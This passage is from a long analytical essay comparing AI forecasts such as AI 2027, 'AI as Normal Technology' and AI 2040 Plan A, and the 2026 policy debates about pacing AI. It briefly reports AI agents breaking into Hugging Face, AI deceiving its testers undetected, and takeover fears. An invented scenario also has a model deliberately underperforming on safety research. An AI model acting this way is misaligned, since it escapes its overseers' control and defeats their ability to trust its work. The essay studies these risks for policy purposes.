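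Reorganisation takes even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of generative AI use in August 2024. It found that 40% of American adults used the technology, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Suppose that a far better model did all the work in those hours. Even at the upper figure of 3.5%, output per hour of human work would rise by only

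$$\frac{1}{1-0.035}-1 \approx 3.6\%.$$

To gain much more than that, people would have to use AI for more of their work, however good the model was.

This argument is weaker for AI research. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff happens almost entirely inside one company, OpenBrain, which can use a new model for its own research the day training ends. It doesn't have to satisfy a medical regulator or rebuild a factory first.

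Scott Alexander, who wrote the *AI 2027* team's reply, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed AI that builds better AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design would not remove them. For example, an AI would have to try a drug or an economic policy on people to find out whether it works. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

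AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that adoption will be slow and that there are limits on how fast progress can go. Both sides could be partly right. A company could automate its own research quickly and still need years of outside experience before its AI could run a hospital. In that case, *AI 2027*'s account of the first nine months of 2027 would be a better guide than its later account of robot factories.

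### Human control

Fast-takeoff writers mostly assume that very capable AI will gain power, so they want to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI largely with methods from ordinary engineering. A system would get access only to the data and tools its job requires. Auditors would test it before release, circuit breakers would halt it when it crossed a safety threshold, and its actions would be reversible where possible. The paper advises against having a person approve every action, because the reviewer would either approve actions without checking them or work so slowly that the company lost business to a less careful competitor. It predicts that supervising AI will become a growing share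 of human work.

*AI as Normal Technology* expects market forces to do most of the work of enforcing safety, with regulation filling the gaps. It cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. But a crash is visible, and people know which company to blame. If an AI deceives its testers without anyone noticing, the company that makes it may not lose any customers.

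The plan also depends on AI being unable to easily outwit or manipulate the people in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have brought humans to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people better forecasters. Their reply holds only if people can trust the AI that helps them, and in AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers cannot trust theirs.

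In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident fits poorly with "AI as Normal Technology," which locates AI's risks mainly in its deployment. But limited access and close monitoring are standard remedies for this kind of failure, so the incident also supports the paper's advice.

### Resilience or restriction

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economic argument but didn't share their confidence about safety. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute, concedes that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They would protect society through resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting who may build or release AI.

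"AI as Normal Technology" compares keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of public hands to nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military action. Non-proliferation was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and the paper puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. A government determined to restrict access would therefore need to license models, restrict open-weight ones (which anyone can download and run) and perhaps limit access to commercial ones too.

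Resilience consists of many smaller defences. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find their own weaknesses. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, whether or not the customer had used AI. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download them for free, yet defenders have benefited from them because defenders had better access to their own systems.

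A chain of mediocre defences can beat one good one. If an attack has to get past five independent obstacles and each stops half of all attempts, the share that succeeds is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%,$$

compared with 10% for a single control that stops nine attempts in ten. Independence is the doubtful assumption here. An AI that helps an attacker past the first obstacle will probably help with the second as well, and a much more capable AI might defeat all five.

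Governments also have to build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. Britain similarly did not act on every lesson from Exercise Cygnus. If nobody is going to build the defences, a restriction that one president can impose looks more attractive, even if it gains only a few months.

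### What both groups support

In July 2025, contributors to each account attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a statement of what they agreed on. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the final version that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the newsletter of the magazine Asterisk.

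It lists eleven points. The first is that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans. The second is that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. The two groups agree about what would follow from strong AGI but disagree about when it will come. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the world.

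They all thought that AI might soon beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark, yet in 2029 still sometimes fail to book a flight. They also agreed that companies have not solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous.

The table compares the policies each group favours. The *AI 2027* entries on export controls, licensing and open models are inferences from the scenario's plot and the team's later call for a pause.

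| Policy | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, audits and whistleblower protection | Support | Support |
| Export controls on chips | Probably favour, since a lead over China gives the United States time to slow down | Call them a modest step, but a weak defence against misuse |
| Licensing of models | Probably favour, since a pause needs someone with authority over training | Oppose |
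| Slowing AI research | Support, first by moving computing power elsewhere | Would concentrate on deployment instead |
| Open-weight models | Probably oppose for the strongest models, since one stolen model nearly erases the American lead | Oppose restrictions |

An official who can't decide between the accounts could start with transparency, the first row of the table. It would impose little burden if AI turns out to be normal, and it would provide early evidence if AI does not. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that even these shared proposals had produced no concrete federal action.

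### A story against an essay

*AI 2027* presents its forecast as a story, with a president, a whistleblower and a committee that splits 6–4, while Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on a four-stage diagram and some history. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045 and considered their lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that scenario forecasting only makes sense to people who already share the team's view of how technology works.

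A stronger argument for *AI as Normal Technology* is that policy depends heavily on social effects, which are the part of a scenario that its author is least able to predict. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was impressively accurate about the technology, but he conceded to one of the paper's authors that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. A planner could still use a story about slow adoption, just as Shell's managers used scenarios in which no crisis came.

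Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, suggested that the essay's title could become a "bumper-sticker-worthy" catchphrase for policy experts, and Prospect reduced the argument to the claim that AI is not magic. Such short versions are easy to misread. When interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, its authors were puzzled, because they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving quickly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their thesis.

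Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of the "AI as Normal Technology" thesis as "almost tautological", since nearly everyone accepts that AI affects society through its use. That makes the thesis much harder to test than a scenario that assigns dates to events. To help settle the debate, they planned to turn their agent leaderboard into an early warning system for important new AI abilities.

Few officials have publicly cited either account. Vance referred to *AI 2027* without naming it, and Lord Pitkeathley named it in Parliament. The clearest sign of official attention to the essay is a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*. The World Bank's invitation to Narayanan does not show whether any government took the essay's advice.

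The numbers are too small for *AI 2027*'s lead to mean much. The count probably also understates the reach of *AI as Normal Technology*, because people can compare AI to electricity without citing a source. Without citations, the essay's influence is also hard to prove. Vance used the example of the cash machine a month after the essay appeared, but economists had been telling that story for years.

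Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already shared their view but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. "AI as Normal Technology" gave them reasons to keep that view. An official who already preferred light regulation could have used the essay in the same way.

### The Trump administration divides

The Trump administration spent 2025 promoting rapid development of AI. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American primacy in AI as a matter of national security let officials portray any slowdown as a strategic danger.

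In the spring of 2026, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model caused days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). By June the administration was proposing to vet models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that technology companies that had bet on a hands-off president were reeling, and that some missed Biden's approach. Senior officials met almost daily over the following months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

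*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described divisions over strategy within the administration's AI team at the start of September, when the administration was asking other countries to follow its lead. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

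Trump responded two days later by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump had made the debate starkly personal.

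The White House then set up a "super intelligence" task force with 120 days to produce recommendations. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) and Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describe where the main figures stood.

| Official | Reported position in September and October 2026 | Closer account |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Takeover is a hoax, and guardrails help China | Neither |
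| Vice President Vance | Suspicious of AI firms that ask for regulation | Neither |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, Treasury | Open to some oversight, including voluntary model reviews | Compatible with both |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Washington should stay out of the way | Partly normal technology |
| David Sacks, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon | Wary of a slowdown and of rules that reduce competition | Partly normal technology |
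| Scott Kupor, task force co-chair | No rigid law, perhaps regulation by several agencies, with outside audits | Normal technology |

In the statements reported here, none of these officials names *AI 2027* or the essay.

Trump's dismissal of takeover only superficially resembles the normal technology view. He considers himself a sufficient guardrail, while Narayanan and Kapoor want strong public institutions, safety rules and government experts who can evaluate AI. They also cited the administration's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of government control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with the company after it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

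Kupor is the best match. He told Curi that fixed rules could have unintended consequences and suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour several regulators, each responsible for a sector. But Kupor is a Silicon Valley veteran, and those ideas were common there well before 2025. He also trusts companies to arrange their own audits, whereas the joint article calls for governments to require transparency.

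Wiles and Bessent's support for model reviews fits the joint article better than the policies either side proposes separately. The Commerce Department runs the reviews, despite Lutnick's views, and has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The alarm over Mythos is enough to explain this policy, so Wiles and Bessent may not have changed their overall view of AI.

### The evidence of 2026

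Economic evidence still favoured the normal technology view in the spring. Thompson noted that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Slow adoption would produce this pattern. However, the *AI 2027* team had agreed in the joint article that the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029, so an ordinary economy in 2026 does little to show which account is right.

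To see how little, suppose that a reader starts with even odds. Suppose also that an ordinary economy in 2026 is 95% likely if the normal technology view is right and 85% likely if a fast takeoff is coming (invented figures). After seeing the economic data, the reader should give the normal technology view a probability of

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.85} \approx 53\%.$$

Evidence from inside the laboratories better distinguishes between the two views. On his website, Jack Clark of Anthropic writes that AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, when it also helped write new proofs. Mythos then found previously unknown flaws in software, and during 2026 AI began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. The joint article had predicted that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That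 prediction has already proved too cautious for mathematics.

The same article, which the *AI 2027* team also signed, predicted that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, they and three colleagues objected that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, which is a substantial change from the article's prediction.

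METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence for a fast takeoff. Suppose that such a speed-up is 40% likely if a takeoff is coming and 10% likely if it is not (these figures are also invented). The reader who had put the normal technology view at 53% should then lower it to about 22%. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that their view allows for faster research and raise the 10% to 30%, which would leave the reader at about 46%. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely the speed-up is under their view, and they had never given a number. The joint article says only that automating part of AI research would accelerate progress, "but not dramatically so".

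Later that month, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the government technology news site Nextgov, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Officials who follow the specialist press were by then reading a version of the *AI 2027* forecast, whether or not they knew its source.

The case for slow adoption outside the laboratories held up better in 2026 than the case for slow progress inside them. Building resilience remains useful under both the normal-technology and fast-takeoff accounts, though a government that expects superintelligence within a year or two has much less time to do it.

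### Making AI look inevitable

Some scholars object to confident accounts of AI's future, whether hopeful or fearful. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's case for acceleration, and a statement from DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. It concludes that the movements behind them all treat AI's path as largely fixed, which narrows the choices that seem realistic. For example, governments can only try to contain superintelligence if it is coming regardless, and they should stay out of the way if progress is bound to bring abundance.

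They also describe an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. The study argued that such promises reinforce themselves because investments require returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a similar loop in forecasting. For example, Bostrom based his expectation of human-level AI by mid-century on surveys of researchers, many of whom had probably already absorbed the belief that it was coming.

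These are studies of texts, so they can show which options a writer left out, but not that an official dropped an option after reading the text. Oldenburg and Papyshev also did not examine *AI 2027* or the normal technology essay. Their criticism applies only partly to *AI 2027*. The committee's vote decides whether humanity survives, but superintelligence arrives within a few months in both endings, and nobody in the story manages to prevent it.

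Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines the future, and say that human choices could even produce a world like *AI 2027*. They say that some of the speed limits exist because regulators enforce them, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. A government that removed such rules would also remove part of the reason to expect slow change. Readers could miss this if they take the history of electricity in the paper as a promise that change will be slow whatever governments do.

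## AI 2040: Plan A and scenario sets: advocating and exploring

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", its second long scenario, following *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its launch post. The stated aim of *AI 2027* was accuracy, whereas Plan A is an advocacy scenario, in which the recommended policy succeeds.

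### The agreement with China

Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts his median date for superintelligence at 2030 if nobody slows down. In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. By 2028 the AI companies have grown so large that AI dominates the presidential election. Kokotajlo said in the Lawfare podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, recorded in August, that the winner then has five main options, which the team orders from fastest to slowest.

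| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed |
| C | Slows by a few months for safety, but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Does the same and holds China back, by anything from stricter export controls to military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slow, public build-up that each side can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut advanced AI development down |

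In the main story the new president chooses Plan A. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the first steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Inspectors then trace the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records lead to many of the others. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. These all go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can monitor the other.

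Companies use some of these data centres for research, where they train new models and publish everything except the finished weights. The others serve customers and stay private, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training. Publishing the research would let outside scientists check a company's safety claims and make it much harder for a company to give a popular chatbot a hidden political agenda.

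Publication also gives everyone else the leaders' methods, which is how Plan A spreads AI among companies and countries. In the scenario, dozens of companies catch up. Kokotajlo wants the best AI in several countries because a government could nationalise all the leading companies if they were on its territory.

From the early 2030s, both governments raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, once AI matches the top human experts. Enormous numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, then work on making superintelligence safe. Life outside the data centres still changes quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, the scenario's economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

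The last part of the plan deals with what happens if the agreement fails. By then the world would have far more chips than in 2029, so a new race would be faster than the old one. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, which means that speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. With a hundred times as much, research goes

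$$\sqrt{100} = 10$$

times as fast, and a takeoff that would have lasted a year lasts about five weeks. Plan A therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country holds a kill switch for the other's. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them quickly in a conflict. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and hopes it would give two frightened governments something to do other than fire missiles.

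### Why the slowdown lasts only ten years

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control treaties tend to lapse, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might eventually succeed, and better hardware will one day let small groups train dangerous models.

The team's own estimate, as Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports it, is a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is

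$$1 - 0.52^{1/10} \approx 6\%$$

a year. Over 25 years it adds up to about 80%, which is a fair argument against a very long shutdown. But the risk need not stay constant. A treaty that survived its first few years might become harder to leave, and a shutdown that built no new data centres would leave less to race with if it failed.

The story is also unlikely to come true. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even at 20%, the chance that governments adopt it and keep it in good order for ten years is about 10%, and the story's other details make the full scenario less likely still. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, a risk he considers terrible but better than the alternatives.

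### The assumption of political agreement

The most common complaint from people who accept that superintelligence may be near is that the story begins after the hardest part. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. Semafor said the story read "a bit like a fairy tale". Alexander partly agrees, because America makes only good choices in the story, although the team tried to make every other country behave as it naturally would.

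Friedman's best argument is that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can't resolve this disagreement over terms, though they can show whether a country is keeping its promises. Friedman also notes that the team's assessment lists core work on verification as not started or behind schedule, though in the story verification is running worldwide in about three years.

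In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that agreements often look impossible until governments sign them. He points to COVID-19, when governments closed most of the economy and sent people trillions in cash, which almost nobody had thought possible in January 2020. Alexander makes a related argument, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that real change comes in a crisis and that the people with a plan ready get to shape it. Both replies are reasons to write a plan in advance, but neither shows that this bargain exists, and the pandemic measures did not require one government to trust another.

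Plan A also drew criticism over privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay, says that the plan lets governments read nearly everything people send to AI. By its account, the guarantee that nobody stores customers' requests covers only the first 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power (an H100 is a common AI chip) and not the further 100 billion, so only about one millionth of the total is protected. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, and that governments would find surveillance easier under Plans B, C and D. His offer to change the figure suggests that the surveillance isn't essential to the deal. However, the deal would also work without the privacy rules, which the essay expects governments to drop.

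The essay is also sceptical of the kill switches. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, but no comparable signal would show that a rival had begun an AI takeoff. A leader might destroy the data centres over a false alarm, or because the rival's economy depended on them more.

### The proposals to pace AI

Nineteen days after Plan A came out, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to the American government. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools a slowdown would need. The programmer Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, and quotes the petition's call for "an international effort".

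Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found the petition very encouraging, but he did not claim credit for it. The timing suggests that Plan A probably had little influence. A petition that more than 1,200 people from rival companies will sign usually takes weeks to negotiate, and the break-in at Hugging Face had just given them a reason to sign. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he also described the break-in as the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

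The influence of events on forecasts is easier to trace. After the break-in, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut it for Plan D, the full-speed race, from 30% to 20%.

More specific proposals followed in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits in November, measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

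Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the same day. He wants a law that makes companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

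These delays are much shorter than Plan A's. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is a year and six model generations away. A 14-day wait for each generation adds at most 12 weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 12 to 18 months, while Plan A adds ten years.

As reported, the proposals also lack Plan A's unusual details: none includes published research, kill switches or data centres in Mongolia. OpenAI's rising limit is the closest match, because Plan A has a ceiling that governments raise in steps. But AI companies' own safety policies had been requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models since 2023, so OpenAI need not have taken the idea from Plan A.

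Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, doesn't regard Amodei's proposals as equivalent to Plan A. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but objects that it hardly mentions other countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

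Kokotajlo himself is a better documented route to officials. A list of smaller measures published alongside the scenario includes a limit on the computing power companies may use for research, with 20% as an example. When he testified to Hawley's subcommittee in September, he recommended two things, transparency and a limit of this kind. Senators therefore heard part of Plan A from one of its authors, though without the story. This counts as attention and a place on the agenda.

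### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote *Advanced AI possible futures* for European policymakers. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings.

In the Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits. By 2026 models still fail at basic reasoning, a shortage of data slows progress, and American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 smaller and cheaper systems run locally in many languages. The scenario then splits into two endings. In "A Bright Winter", slower, decentralised AI brings resilience, trust and wide access. The other is called "Decentralised Mayhem". A European official who hopes AI will slow down therefore has to consider how slow AI could also go badly. With only one ending, readers could easily confuse what the technology does with how well people handle it.

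CFG began with a systematic method for choosing scenarios and then relied more on judgement. Its staff, some of whom had done foresight work in the EU, drafted the stories, and outside experts criticised them in structured sessions. CFG also talked informally with other scenario writers, including the *AI 2027* team, so the two projects are not fully independent, and a fast takeoff in both shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

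CFG arranges the five scenarios on two axes, but says that it has not defined the dimensions precisely and that each position is approximate. Using axes keeps the scenarios from being five versions of one story, but all five can still leave out the same possible future, as Britain's 2019 risk assessment left out a disease like COVID-19.

The opening of Plateau is already out of date. By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving open problems in mathematics and the companies were still spending heavily. Plateau was never presented as a forecast, and an official could still move the plateau to 2029 and ask the same questions, but would first have to notice that the published dates no longer hold.

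The British government published a similar set in October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The five scenarios for 2030, from the Government Office for Science, differed in how capable AI became, who controlled it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. In one, powerful open-source models act with surprising independence. In another, AI disappoints, and investors begin to look for other investments. The office varied more factors than the two in CFG's set, which makes it harder to tell how any one of them affects the result. Neither set includes a policy recommendation.

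### Exercises in which officials play the parts

Tabletop exercises require participants to commit to decisions. The AI Futures Project's version takes about half a day and starts from a situation like the middle of *AI 2027*. Around a dozen players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership and the head of the leading lab. One plays the AI, and the others can't be sure of its goals. In each round, the players say what they do over the next few months, negotiate, and learn the results from the organisers.

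Intelligence Rising, a game developed by British and American researchers, covers a longer period. Teams playing governments and technology companies decide which AI capabilities to develop and which policies to announce or keep secret, and facilitators work out what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. International agreements often emerged and then came under strain, which gives some support to the AI 2040 team's pessimism about how long Plan A's agreement would last.

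The review is mainly evidence of how this game plays out. The facilitators who ran the sessions also drew the lessons, and the rules they had written made some results more likely than others. The review does not check whether players later made different decisions at work. The AI Futures Project has run exercises with people who work in public policy and used exercises in writing Plan A, but this shows only that the exercises influenced Plan A's authors, not that they influenced officials. To test for an effect on players, the organisers could ask them for a probability and a preferred policy before the session, straight afterwards and six months later, and ask people on the waiting list the same questions.

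An exercise can also be right and have no effect. Kokotajlo's example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of Japan's war games beforehand, the player commanding the American fleet ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. However, people retell this story because the game turned out to be right, and they are less likely to remember games that predicted ambushes that never came.

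### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a policy writes out, date by date, what would happen if a government adopted it. Kokotajlo says that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when written out this way, or at least have problems their proponents had missed.

Take the legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, and suppose that Congress sets it at 60 days. The following story is invented.

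On 1 March 2028 a lab finishes training a new model, and by law it must wait 60 days before using it. Meanwhile, its engineers start work on the next generation using a copy saved three weeks earlier, which writes code almost as well and doesn't legally count as a new model. On day 40, outside testers find signs that the finished model is deliberately doing badly at safety research. The law requires the lab to wait but not to fix anything, so on day 61 the lab starts using the model alongside the saved copy. In May a Chinese company releases something nearly as good. The lab asks the Commerce Department to waive the next wait, and the department discovers that the law doesn't specify who may grant a waiver.

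Congress could deal with the saved copy by writing a better definition, and with the test results by making permission depend on passing the tests. The waiver is harder to fix, because whoever grants it will be under the most pressure in exactly the situation Congress wrote the law for. The dates in the story make these problems easier to notice, since the writer has to say what the engineers do on day two, but someone could have listed the problems without a story.

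A policy's success in such a story is weak evidence that it would work, because the writer decides what goes wrong. A supporter of the bill could have written that the testers found nothing. The story also gives no estimate of how likely these events are. Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games, in which one player's job is to make the plan fail.

Critics did some of that work on Plan A. In its account of 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators consider this too dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other before eventually agreeing to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focused on this passage because it shows that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes before somebody uses the kill switch. Kokotajlo replied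 that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that the arrangement would still be better than the present one. A shorter policy paper might have said that the parties would "resolve disagreements through consultation", and fewer readers would have noticed the gap.

Kokotajlo also came to regret that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An official who adopted the plan's order of events in July would have been following advice that Kokotajlo had revised by August.

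### Telling exploration from advocacy

Counting the futures in a scenario work is easy but can mislead. It is better to ask whether the author worked as hard on the futures they dislike as on the one they prefer. CFG has ten endings, and AI 2040: Plan A has five plans. Plan A itself gets a year-by-year account and more than a dozen supplements, but a member of the AI Futures Project team explains in a discussion of the launch post that the stories for the other plans have less detail and trail off ambiguously.

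Stated probabilities are of limited use for this purpose. Wack's exploratory scenarios had none, while Plan A gives low odds for its own recommendation. Probabilities do show whether an author expects the story to happen. Readers should be most careful with a single confident story that has no stated probability.

It also helps to know who chose the ending. In a good exercise, the players determine it within the rules. In Dark Winter, the organisers had largely settled it beforehand, although former officials appeared to make the decisions. Plan A sets its ending openly, by assuming that America would act wisely.

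Finally, a reader can check whether a scenario ever shows its favoured policy failing. In *Slaughterbots*, disaster follows because governments have not banned the weapons, and the film never shows anyone evading a ban. Plan A does better because, according to Mowshowitz, it considers versions in which China cheats aggressively or regulators approve a flawed argument that a system is safe. Its main story still ends well, so someone who reads only the main story will see the policy succeed.

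Some texts both advocate and explore. Plan A's website calls it "a detailed forecast and recommendation", although the launch post says it is not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. The claim about tracing 98.5% of the chips is a forecast that engineers can check. Plan A also assumes that America will show good judgement. China's consent is partly a forecast and partly an assumption, since the authors think it plausible but also need it for the plot.

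Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the drafts, called the result "selective optimism" and complained that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them. Few readers will open it, so labeling each step in the main text would have served them better.

Advocacy in scenarios is less of a problem when several advocates write them. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asks for many competing stories, some predictive and some recommending rival plans. An official considering Amodei's waiting period could then read one story by its supporters and another by Lifland's team, and look for the first month in which the two differ.

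## Experiments comparing stories with numbers

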